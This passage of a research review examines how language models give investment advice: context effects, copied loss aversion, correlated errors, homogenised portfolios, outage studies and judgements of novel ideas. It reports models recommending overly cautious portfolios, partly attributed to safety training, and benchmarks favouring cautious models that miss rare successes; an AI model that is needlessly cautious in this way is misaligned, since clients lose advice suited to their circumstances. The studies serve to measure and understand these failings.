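The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. In the main experiment, the model chose an investment soon after describing the picture, but estimated the probability only after seeing the stock's latest payoff. When Zheng asked about the probability directly after the picture, the pictures affected both the investment choice and the probability estimate. Irrelevant context may therefore affect the models' beliefs more than the main result suggests. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models, so it may matter less with current assistants. Where it occurs, the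 same client could get riskier or safer advice depending on what came up earlier in the conversation.

### Do models copy human biases?

Caution could also come from imitating people. A well-known example is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, measured it by offering models coin tosses that won $6 or lost some amount. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5, its loss aversion is estimated as

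$$\lambda=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{4}+\frac{6}{5}\right)=1.35$$

A loss-aversion score of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. With no other information, GPT-4o scored 1.09, so it was only slightly loss-averse, and Qwen 2.5 72B leaned towards taking the bets. The researchers then gave the models the abstract of a review of 150 human studies that found an average score of 1.96. GPT-4o's score rose to 1.79 and Qwen's to 1.17. An abstract reporting almost no loss aversion lowered GPT-4o's score to 1.04.

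The prompts with abstracts told the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have been following that instruction. A separate test avoided this problem. The researchers described a made-up experiment in which people were either loss-averse or unusually willing to gamble, then asked for the model's own choices. After reading about loss-averse people in a large experiment, GPT-4o scored 1.26 and Qwen scored 1.74. After reading about the gamblers, they scored 1.07 and 0.94. The effect was about the same whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43, which suggests that the models copied the result regardless of how reliable it was.

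Models can therefore pick up a bias from text they have just read, but they don't necessarily show every bias described in their training data. Extensive research on loss aversion was available long before these models, yet GPT-4o's default score was much closer to 1 than to 1.96, so loss aversion is a poor explanation for its cautious portfolios.

### Where the caution comes from

Sampling at a low temperature can make recommendations more uniform because it raises the probability of the likeliest answers. It can therefore exaggerate a model's existing caution, but not create it. Suppose a model gives portfolios 3, 4, 5 and 6 probabilities of 40, 25, 20 and 15%, an average of 4.1. At a temperature of 0.5, which Baeckström and Matkovskyy requested, the probabilities become about 56, 22, 14 and 8%, and the average falls to 3.7. If portfolio 6 were the likeliest and 3 the least likely, the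 average would rise instead.

Safety training is a better-supported explanation, because the experiment on five models changed their training and then found more cautious choices. But it can't be the whole explanation, because some newer assistants recommend more risk than human advisers, though their developers presumably trained them for safety too. GPT-4o's average allocation also changed by more than half the portfolio when the prompt described an adviser, with no change in training.

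The literature on prudent investing seems to explain more of the pattern. Its standard advice is to build up a reserve, buy diversified funds and hold fewer shares with age, which is close to what GPT-5.2 recommended in the lifetime simulations. This is riskier than keeping all savings in cash, but it may be too cautious for the rich clients of private banks. Most of the ten fictional clients were multimillionaires, who can afford larger losses than the ordinary households for whom most personal finance advice is written.

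This explanation also fits the earlier evidence that models' answers can lean towards what people ought to do rather than what they actually do. But it is still an inference, because none of these studies changed the financial advice in a model's training data. An easier test would be to have advisers and models recommend portfolios for clients with ordinary incomes as well as rich ones. If models are applying advice meant for ordinary households, their recommendations should be closer to the advisers' for the ordinary clients than for the rich ones. If safety training has made models cautious about risk in general, they should recommend safer portfolios than the advisers do for both groups.

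## Would many people who follow the same models make the same choices?

Advice can be sound for each person who follows it and still put a whole population at risk. Suppose a hundred farmers can choose among several varieties of wheat, each of which fails one year in twenty. If they plant different varieties, the region loses about 5% of its crop in an average year. If they all plant the same variety, each farmer runs the same risk as before, but about once in twenty years the region loses its whole crop.

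Investment advice can work the same way. Even if every recommended portfolio had the right amount of risk for its owner, millions of similar portfolios could all do badly at the same time.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose n investors each misjudge a company's value, with errors of the same typical size σ (the standard deviation). If the errors are independent, those who value the company too highly mostly offset those who value it too low. If any two investors' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

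$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of m independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent investors, or voters, that the correlated group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A small correlation between errors has a large effect in a large group. If a million investors each misjudge a value by about 20%, their average estimate is off by about 0.02% when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.01, the million are only as accurate as about 100 independent investors, and their average is off by about 2%. Adding more investors hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent investors cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

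The harm also depends on what people buy. If a million savers choose a fund that tracks the whole stock market, they spread their money across companies roughly in proportion to size, so they do little to make one company overpriced relative to another. If they all chose the same three companies instead, they could push up those companies' prices, and would lose money together if the prices fell.

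### Advice for a thousand clients

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked them to build a portfolio for each client from 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The profiles varied in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance and other characteristics. Ross and Lo kept these characteristics nearly uncorrelated so that they could separate the effect of age, for example, from that of wealth.

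They measured how alike two clients' portfolios were with weighted Jaccard similarity. If p and q are the proportions of money that the two portfolios put in each product i, the similarity is

$$J=\frac{\sum_i \min(p_i,q_i)}{\sum_i \max(p_i,q_i)}$$

Similarity ranges from 0 for portfolios with no product in common to 1 for identical portfolios. If one client has 60% in an index fund and 40% in bonds, and another has the reverse, the smaller of the two shares in each product add up to 80% and the larger ones to 120%, so the similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67.

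The effective number of holdings in the table is one divided by the sum of the squared portfolio shares, so five equal holdings count as five.

| Model | Similarity between clients | Similarity with web search | Effective holdings | Effective holdings with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.26 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.33 | 0.42 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.38 | 0.42 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
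| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

A similarity of 0.36 means two clients had roughly 53% of their money in the same products, and 0.43 means roughly 60%. Requiring web search spread each client's money more widely but made different clients' portfolios more alike for three of the four models. The prompt told the models to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions, which are the same for every client. Ross and Lo suggest that the search results drew the models towards the same current products.

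No human advisers did the same task, so these figures don't show whether models give more uniform advice than people do. The invented clients' savings ranged from nothing to $8 million regardless of age or income. Real clients probably differ less, so their portfolios might be even more alike, and some of that similarity would be appropriate.

### When one answer decides the portfolio

To find out which details influenced the portfolios, Ross and Lo trained simple statistical models to predict each GPT model's recommendations from the client profiles. They then calculated each characteristic's share of the predictive weight, s, and added up the squares:

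$$FC=\sum_j s_j^2$$

This feature concentration is 1 if a single characteristic decides everything and 0.1 if ten characteristics matter equally. It was 0.78 for the proportion that GPT-4o put in shares, almost entirely because the client's self-reported risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight. The statistical model explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's allocations to shares, so it approximates them well.

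Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision with many relevant factors comes to depend on one or two. They report that risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight in most models. Their detailed figures for shares range slightly more widely, from 53.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 88.2% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 55.3%.

High feature concentration is sometimes justified. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important characteristic was whether the client was saving for education, which is reasonable because the menu included a college savings plan that makes sense only for such clients. But the proportion in shares should also depend on how soon clients need the money and how much they can afford to lose. A 70-year-old who describes himself as aggressive but needs his savings in three years should not get the same portfolio as an equally aggressive 30-year-old.

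The finding helps explain why models in the study by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues followed stated risk preferences but adjusted less than bankers did when they had to infer them. It also suggests how errors could become correlated. Ross and Lo cite research showing that investors overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. If a model relies mainly on clients' stated risk tolerance, it could move many of them into shares after prices have risen and out of shares after a fall. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could do so by changing only the risk answers to match those real investors gave at different times.

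Rounding also removes some differences between clients' portfolios. Without web search, 89–100% of the recommended percentages were multiples of five, so a small difference in clients' circumstances often could not change the portfolio.

### The same few companies

Portfolios are most worrying for a population when they concentrate on individual companies. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 16,200 investment questions to seven models from 2024 or earlier, five times each. The questions varied the budget, time horizon, risk tolerance, market conditions and preferred type of investment. Of the money that Alibaba's Qwen-Plus recommended investing in shares, 31.57% went to Apple. An investor in a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies would have held around 7% in Apple at the end of 2024, less than a quarter as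 much.

In all seven models' recommendations, Microsoft was among the top three companies by amount of money, and Apple was among the top two for six of the models. GPT-4o named 3.54 companies per reply on average and included Microsoft in about 83% of replies. The models therefore repeated their own choices and also agreed with one another on familiar companies.

The models agreed much less on the rest. The overlap between two models' full lists of recommended companies was never above 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure counts a company that a model named once as much as one it named thousands of times. If many people followed the models, the most frequent choices would matter more because most of the money would go to them.

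Zhi and colleagues mainly use the Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally often and approaches 1 when a few products dominate. It averaged 0.95 for money invested in shares. The index can mislead because it covers only products that the model recommended at least once. A model that always recommended Apple would score 0, but it would score higher, and so appear more biased, if it also occasionally recommended many other companies. The percentage of money going to the leading company is easier to interpret.

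The format may also have favoured famous names, because the prompt asked only for stock codes and amounts. Asking for one-word answers similarly made "Picasso" more common in Parikh's census. The models disagreed about how to divide money among shares, funds, savings and cryptocurrency. Qwen-Plus put 65% in mutual funds, GPT-4o favoured savings and GPT-3.5 favoured shares. People who followed different models could therefore take different amounts of risk but own shares in similar companies.

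People who make the same investments can lose money at the same time. Voronina, Romanko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction*, asked twelve models from five developers to choose and weight 20 companies in each sector of the S&P 500. Many of the portfolios did better than their sector's index in the calm first quarter of 2025, and many did worse in the volatile second quarter. Portfolios drawn from the same sector will move together to some extent anyway, so this pattern doesn't prove that the models chose the same companies.

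### Opinions that models pick up

Models can also share an error because they read the same opinion. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 reports by stock analysts, each opening with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and 0.3% bearish. Hu and Zhao labelled 30% of the companies bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish based on how their shares then performed.

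Models read each report and gave their own rating. GPT-5 matched the analyst's rating 94.6% of the time when the report included its opening sentence, which stated that rating, and 87.4% when the sentence was removed. Claude Sonnet 4 matched it 90.6% and 79.5% of the time. Always answering "bullish" would have matched 72%. Most of the agreement therefore didn't depend on seeing the explicit rating, which is unsurprising because the rest of the report argues for it.

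To separate the effect of the rating from that of the argument, the researchers also ran the test with a false rating in place of the true one. The models moved towards the false rating too, so they were giving weight to an opinion even when the evidence in the report contradicted it.

Agreeing with analysts did not make the models good forecasters. With the analysts' ratings included, the models were right about 33% of the time, the same as the analysts, whereas always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time on these labels. If assistants from different companies read the same analysts, comparing the assistants' answers will not reveal the analysts' optimism.

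### Three models, one vote

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day in 189 cases. All three calls were Buys in 97.0% of the cases in calm markets, and in 95.6% of those when the Nasdaq-100 had fallen over roughly the previous month.

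A call was correct if the share price moved in the predicted direction over about the next 20 trading days. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.96, so the three models were worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.96}\approx 1.03$$

independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a typical model alone. Three independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority 64.9% of the time.

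The near-perfect correlation follows almost automatically from the models' near-unanimous choice of Buy. Three advisers who always recommend buying are right or wrong together even if their reasons differ. The figure of 1.03 therefore measures how little their votes add to one another, but it doesn't show that the models reason alike. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for how often each model chooses Buy, averaged 0.64, well above the zero expected by chance.

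The data also leave out days when a model recommended holding a stock. Of DeepSeek's 746 calls, 205 (27.5%) were Sells. For most of these, at least one other model made no Buy or Sell call, so they did not count as three-way disagreements. An investor who saw a Buy, a Hold and a Sell would have received much more varied advice than the 97% figure suggests.

Buying was often the right choice. In calm markets, the prices of these stocks rose in 53.2% of the 20-day periods, and unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time. After a fall in the index, prices rose in 61.9% of the periods, and unanimous Buys were right 69.0% of the time. The unanimous calls were right slightly more often than prices rose overall, but the difference could be chance because the samples contain only 97 and 58 calls, many covering overlapping periods.

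The models lean towards optimism rather than caution, which fits the earlier evidence that models take more risk when picking companies than when picking a portfolio for a client. People can lean the same way, since 830 of Zhang's own 833 calls in the record were Buys. But Zhang was collecting the models' opinions at the time, so these calls are not an independent human baseline.

The record comes from one author's trading system, includes only one major sell-off and covers stocks that the author chose, some of them during the study. It is better evidence about the danger of counting these three votes as independent than about how models behave across the whole market.

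Other evidence suggests that agreement depends on the task. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, had six leading models judge news headlines and predict share returns. The predictions differed substantially between providers and time horizons, which the researchers attribute to differences in causal reasoning, not noise. The two findings are compatible, because models choosing between two labels can both say Buy even if one predicts a 1% gain and the other a 9% gain. That difference would matter to someone deciding how much to invest.

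Models also share errors outside finance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 300 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. According to Zhang's summary, they found that the models' errors were substantially correlated, and that the correlation was highest among larger and more accurate models, even those with different designs and providers. Some correlation is inevitable because some questions are hard for every model. But if the best models share the most errors, consulting several of them protects a user less than their individual accuracy suggests.

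These models can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Hansen and Lee (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested AI agents in classic herding experiments, where each participant has private information and can see what others have done. According to Xiaoxue He's summary in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), the agents relied more on their private information than people do, though instructions to maximise profit could make them follow the herd. Ignoring the crowd stops agents from copying one another, but it doesn't prevent uniform choices if every agent's private view comes from the same model.

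Instructions can also make models behave differently. In a simulated stock market, Lopez-Lira (2025) found that models consistently followed assigned strategies, such as looking for undervalued companies or buying shares whose prices were rising. People who ask for different strategies can therefore make different choices with the same model. The uniformity in Zhang's record would matter most to people who ask whether to buy without specifying a strategy.

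### Does the sameness pass to people?

People can ignore or combine models' advice, so the same advice need not lead to the same decisions. Most experiments on this question concern creative work. In an influential 2024 study, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly than those written without help, but the stories were also more alike.

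de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. On average, AI use made people's work more alike, and publication bias did not explain the result. A shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen piece of AI-assisted work would be more similar to its peers than an unassisted piece about 59% of the time, where no effect would give 50%.

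This effect is small, much smaller than the differences between models' and people's answers in Parikh's census. One likely reason is that people contribute their own ideas and don't all accept the same suggestions. But even a small effect can matter when millions of people use similar assistants, because a shared shift doesn't average out in a large group the way independent differences do.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the studies covered idea generation, writing, visual art and divergent thinking (producing many possible answers to an open request). None of these is judgement or forecasting. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where participants had to solve a defined problem such as improving public transport. Of the four categories, this is the closest to advice about a decision, so the effect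 on judgement may not be smaller than the average.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect when people choose investments than when they write stories. Investors have to consider their own income, debts and plans, which story writers can ignore. They describe these in their own words, and the experiment by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues showed that the wording changes a model's advice. They may also check a suggestion more carefully than participants in a writing experiment, because their own savings are at risk.

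Greater similarity would also have different effects in choices than in writing. If ten people write the same story, readers lose variety, but if ten people who each held shares in only one risky company all switch to the same broad fund, each is probably better off even though their portfolios are more alike. A fair test of judgement would therefore have to measure the quality of the choices as well as their similarity.

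Some studies found that people's work stayed more alike after they had stopped using AI, and some found the effect outside the laboratory. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider both conclusions tentative because few studies support them. If the effect does persist after people stop using AI, comparing investors who currently use an assistant with those who don't would understate its influence.

### Evidence from investors' trades

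The effect of AI advice on the market is limited by the share of investors who follow it. FX News Group's *eToro survey reveals retail investors increasingly adopt AI tools* reports that 19% of the individual investors surveyed used AI tools to choose or change their investments, up from 13% a year earlier. If 19% of a large population made exactly the same error and everyone else made independent errors, the population's average error would be about 19% of the shared one. Real users don't all make the same error, so the effect would be smaller.

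ChatGPT outages make it possible to look for such an effect in real trading. Xiaoxue He studied 21 complete outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days. Individual investors made 6.3% fewer trades during outages, which suggests that some of them were using ChatGPT to trade.

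Stocks also moved together less during outages. In a typical industry, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 20.8% at other times. Three measures of disagreement among investors rose. These results fit the idea that ChatGPT normally makes investors' beliefs more alike, but they don't measure beliefs directly. The disagreement measures rely on unusual trading volume, and news that affects a whole industry can make its stocks move together even if investors don't use a chatbot.

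A more direct sign of similar decisions would be many individual investors buying the same stock at once, or many selling it. If ChatGPT caused this, their orders should have become less one-sided during outages. The study found no significant change, and its estimate was that orders became slightly more one-sided. The balance between buying and selling fluctuated more during outages, which suggests that ChatGPT normally makes it steadier.

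Some of the estimated effects seem too large for the proposed cause. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, but individual investors made only 6.3% fewer trades. The outage days may have been calmer for other reasons. The study excluded days with major economic announcements in some tests and checked the days before the outages, but 21 outages is a small sample for measuring changes in the whole market. On the other hand, some investors may have switched to another chatbot, which would make the true effect of AI larger than the estimate.

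*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses ChatGPT outages but finds that prices took longer to reflect new information when the service was down, which suggests a benefit from its use. To explain how the two findings could both be true, the paper proposes a model in which each additional user brings more information into the market but also adds to the correlated errors, and the errors eventually outweigh the extra information. Among companies more exposed to ChatGPT, the improvement in market efficiency peaked about ten and a half months after its launch.

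Neither outage study links an individual's conversations to that person's trades. In a study of an investment platform, Baldinger followed people who adopted an AI assistant and found that they moved towards index funds and diversified more. According to He's summary of work by Even-Tov and colleagues, a temporary ban on ChatGPT in Italy made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, without affecting risk-adjusted performance. The correlation is probably between the holdings within each person's portfolio, which would mean that access to ChatGPT had helped people diversify. Each portfolio could have become safer while also becoming more like other people's, but the summary includes no measure of similarity between investors.

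## Can models recognise an unconventional option worth taking?

Shared advice does the most harm when everyone passes over the same few options and one of them would have succeeded hugely. Such options are easy to reject because each will probably fail, but an option can be worth taking even when failure is the most likely outcome.

### The likeliest outcome and the best choice

Suppose an investor can put an equal stake into each of 20 ventures. Each venture has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of returning 30 times the stake, and otherwise returns nothing. Someone who predicts "it will fail" every time will be right about 90% of the ventures. Yet the expected return on each is 0.1 × 30, or three times the stake, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

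$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

One success pays 30 times the stake, which more than covers the 20 stakes invested, so the investor profits 88% of the time and loses everything the other 12%.

A venture with this payoff is worth backing, on average, if its chance of success is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. A model that puts the chance at 10% has judged the venture correctly. It goes wrong only if it concludes "don't invest" from "this will probably fail", which is more likely when a user asks for a verdict rather than a probability.

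There is also a good case for conventional answers. The example depends on a 10% chance of success. If the chance were 2%, the expected return would be 0.6 times the stake, and few people can tell a 2% venture from a 10% one by reading a proposal. Unusual proposals are also mostly bad, so even a good judge who recommends them will often be wrong. Suppose 5 in 100 unusual proposals are better than the conventional choice, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the better ones and 80% of the worse ones. The judge will recommend 4 of the 5 better proposals and 19 of the 95 worse ones, so only 17% of the recommended proposals will beat the conventional choice.

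The number of ventures a person can back also matters. Someone who can back only one has a 90% chance of losing the stake. If that person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, the best amount to invest is about 7% of their savings. Many decisions, such as choosing a career or a medical treatment, don't allow such a small bet. A fund that backs 20 ventures can reasonably take risks that 20 people investing separately should each refuse, unless they agree to share the winnings. The fund also needs the ventures to be independent, because if all 20 depended on the same technology, the chance that at least one succeeds could be close to 10%.

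A model should therefore not recommend unconventional options to everyone. But it should be able to recognise the good ones, and give different advice to a fund, which can spread its risk across many investments, than to somebody with one chance.

### How models judge novelty

Recognising a good unconventional option requires judging both whether it is unusual and whether it is good. Most tests cover only novelty, and they use research ideas because expert reviewers have already assessed them.

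Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a benchmark, RINoBench, from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They converted the reviewers' ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven models scored the 277 ideas in a test set, using a summary of each idea and the titles and abstracts of related papers.

The models mostly answered 3 or 4. None of them correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had rated 1 (unoriginal). Five of the seven models, including GPT-5, also missed all 34 ideas rated 5 (outstanding).

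The models' overall accuracy was very poor. The main score, macro-F1, combines the share of ideas at each level that a model identifies with how often its ratings at that level are correct, and gives the five levels equal weight. GPT-5 scored highest, at 17.2 out of 100, but choosing among the five levels at random would score about 18.5. The smallest average error was 0.93 points, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time. Staying near the middle is a sensible way to avoid large errors when unsure, but a judge who does so can't pick out the exceptional ideas.

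The models' written reasons were much better than their scores, and covered most of the reviewers' arguments. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) attributes the gap to a systematic bias towards the rating "medium novel". Its method estimates a model's judgement from its internal activations while it is reasoning, then uses that estimate to guide the final answer. This improved performance by 22.3% over strong baselines, so the models seem to have had information about novelty that their usual answers left out.

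AI reviewers differ in how often they describe work as novel. *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, reports that one system described contributions as novel in 83% of its claims about novelty and another in only 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers.

A model's verdict can also depend on small details of the prompt. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, showed six models pairs of research ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated paper whose reviewers had praised its originality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated the other in a single attempt. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the models that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which. When they removed that sentence, 55.8% of GPT-5.4's verdicts changed and its accuracy fell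 by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%.

The researchers assumed that the human idea was always the more novel one. A computer science professor who didn't know where the ideas came from agreed in all 30 pairs checked, most of which the strongest judge had got wrong. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. It also remained after the researchers rewrote all the ideas in the same format, so differences in writing style are an unlikely cause. Perhaps mentioning reviewers led the model to predict what specialists would think instead of going by how striking an idea sounded.

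Giving the judges related papers helped only a little, and sometimes led them to reject good ideas. In one case, a judge at first agreed with reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel. After seeing a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Many worthwhile new ideas combine familiar ones, so this error could make a model reject the options it ought to notice. Related papers also caused the opposite error, where a judge decided that an unoriginal idea was new.

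Lu and colleagues found similar instability in judgements of practical solutions, such as using household objects for jobs they weren't designed for. When they asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones. A tendency to answer "no", like the one in the moral experiments, could produce these contradictions. The paper's text and a figure caption differ on which label the judge favoured, so the test is evidence of inconsistency but not of a bias towards convention.

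In another test, Lu and colleagues had a model rate 300 film plots, half written by people and half by language models. Only three plots scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. All three were by people, so the few high ratings were correct, but the other 147 human plots fell short. The researchers had labelled every human plot as creative, which is surely too generous. Even so, a model that gives so few high scores would be of little use for finding the best plots.

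### Answers on which people disagree

People often disagree about whether they like an unusual answer. Jiang and colleagues tested how well automatic scores match people's opinions of such answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs of replies, then compared these with scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. The automatic scores matched people's average ratings less closely when replies were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

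This could affect what models learn, because preference tuning magnifies small differences in reward. An unusual answer could almost disappear even though people like it as much as the usual one. The finding doesn't show which kind of answer scores higher, so the usual answer could be the one that almost disappears instead.

Part of the weaker match is probably statistical. Suppose a judge's scores equal the human ratings plus random error, and the correlation between them is 0.70. If researchers keep only a subset of replies whose ratings are half as spread out, the correlation falls to about 0.44, even though the judge scores each reply as accurately as before. When people disagree, their average rating is also less precise, which lowers the correlation further.

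Disagreement is a bigger problem in business, where there may be no shared standard for a model to learn. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had technical and business experts score 307 AI-written product ideas based on patents. The paper measures the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For ideas about language technology, alpha ranged from −0.23 for whether customers needed the product to 0.48 for market size. The experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half than about exact scores.

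Judges given only the scoring rules often agreed with experts no more than chance would predict. Examples of earlier scores helped, especially when they came from the expert whose score the judge was predicting. For innovativeness, however, examples from other experts worked slightly better when the task was to pick out the ideas an expert had scored in the top half. Experts may therefore share more of a standard for innovativeness than for customer need, on which they agreed much less.

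Learning from several experts doesn't necessarily make a judge more conservative. One expert scored an idea for customising medical records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. A judge shown that expert's other scores also gave it 2, but a judge shown scores from several experts gave it 4. Nobody launched the products, so it is impossible to say which score was more accurate.

### Tests against real outcomes

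Models can be quite good at predicting which projects will succeed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) showed models pairs of technology projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which of the two would raise more money. Each model compared every possible pair from a set of 30 projects twice, once in each order. Every project had started after the models' training data ended, and the researchers collected all predictions before the fundraising closed, so the models could not have known the results.

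Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The best of three investors with business-school training got 67% right, and the combined judgement of 346 managers was right for 56%. The test had only 30 projects, so Gemini's lead over the best investor could be chance (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers was clear. The models also did well on a second set of 26 projects, though somewhat less well than on the first.

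Funding was as lopsided as in the venture example. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, and the most successful one received 36% of all the money. The researchers treated each judge's top five projects as its investments. Eleven models captured more than 83% of what the true top five raised, compared with 85% for the managers and only 50% for the investor who had ordered 67% of pairs correctly. Many models can therefore find rare, very successful projects. But a project may raise a lot of money because its appeal is obvious, and the researchers did not measure how unconventional the projects were.

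Start-ups are harder to predict because success is much rarer. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine models anonymous profiles of 9,000 American founders, which described their education and careers before they started their companies. A founder counted as successful if the company was sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. In the real market, 1.9% of comparable founders succeed, compared with 5.6% of those backed by leading venture capital firms. The researchers raised the success rate in their data to 9% to have enough successes to study.

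Precision is the share of the founders a model picks who succeed, and recall is the share of successful founders it picks. Precision depends on the base rate, so the benchmark figures are too high for the real market. If a model makes errors at the same rates there, its precision P in the benchmark converts to a real precision P′ through the odds:

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'}=\frac{P}{1-P}\times\frac{0.019/0.981}{0.09/0.91}\approx 0.196\times\frac{P}{1-P}$$

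The last three columns of the table apply this to 1,000 founders in the real market, of whom 19 would succeed.

| Model | Precision in benchmark | Recall | Precision in real market | Founders picked | Successes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7.4% | 41 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 3.9% | 287 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 2.7% | 478 | 13.1 |

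GPT-5 was usually right when it rejected a founder, but it missed more than 95% of the successful ones. How much this matters depends on the payoff. If an investor put the same stake into every founder a model picked, and each success returned 30 times that stake, GPT-5's picks would make a profit of about 20 stakes, GPT-4o's about 51 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 50, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's would lose about 84. If each success returned 100 times the stake, the picks of both Gemini models would make a profit of more than 800 stakes, and GPT-5's only 77.

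Chen and colleagues rank the models by a score that gives precision more weight than recall, because they consider a bad investment more costly for venture capitalists than a missed success. This suits an investor who has money or time for only a few companies. But when a success returns 30 times the stake, missing it forgoes a profit of 29 times the stake, while backing a failure loses only the stake. The benchmark may therefore favour cautious models that miss rare successes.

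### The risk of hindsight

A model may appear to predict the future because its training data already described what happened. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contain both a news story and later articles about how the market reacted, so a model can learn the two together. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before the test period with versions also trained on later text. Adding the later text raised the average return from one model's stock predictions by about a sixth, from 0.283% to 0.330%.

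Start-up founders are an even harder case, because successful ones become famous. When Chen and colleagues fully anonymised the founders' profiles, GPT-4o's precision fell from 45.8% to 29.1%, and the share of successful founders that o3 found fell from 20.6% to 7.0%. The earlier profiles also contained more useful detail, but the researchers suspect that most of the difference came from models recognising the founders. Even with the final profiles, a model with web search could identify about 15% of a sample of successful founders, compared with about 1% for a model without it.

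Hindsight is a particular problem in tests of unconventional options. A business that seemed absurd when it started may look like an obvious success to a model trained ten years later. The model's approval is therefore weak evidence that it would have backed the business at the time.

### Do models reject unconventional options that later pay off?

None of these studies shows a model recognising an unconventional option worth taking, although such evidence may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence concerns the successful founders GPT-5 rejected, but the researchers did not check whether those founders were unconventional, and GPT-5 rejected almost everyone. The founders' profiles include university rankings and earlier company sales, so a follow-up could test whether models reject successful founders with ordinary backgrounds more often than those with prestigious ones.

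Studies of research ideas give some evidence that models don't generally prefer established ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system that predicts which of two ideas will work better in experiments. Its accuracy did not depend on whether the newer idea was the better one. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. But a new idea can be conventional, for example if it makes a small change to a popular method.

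*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) addresses the related question of how influential papers become when a language model predicts their text poorly. However, a model can predict a paper's text poorly without recommending rejection.

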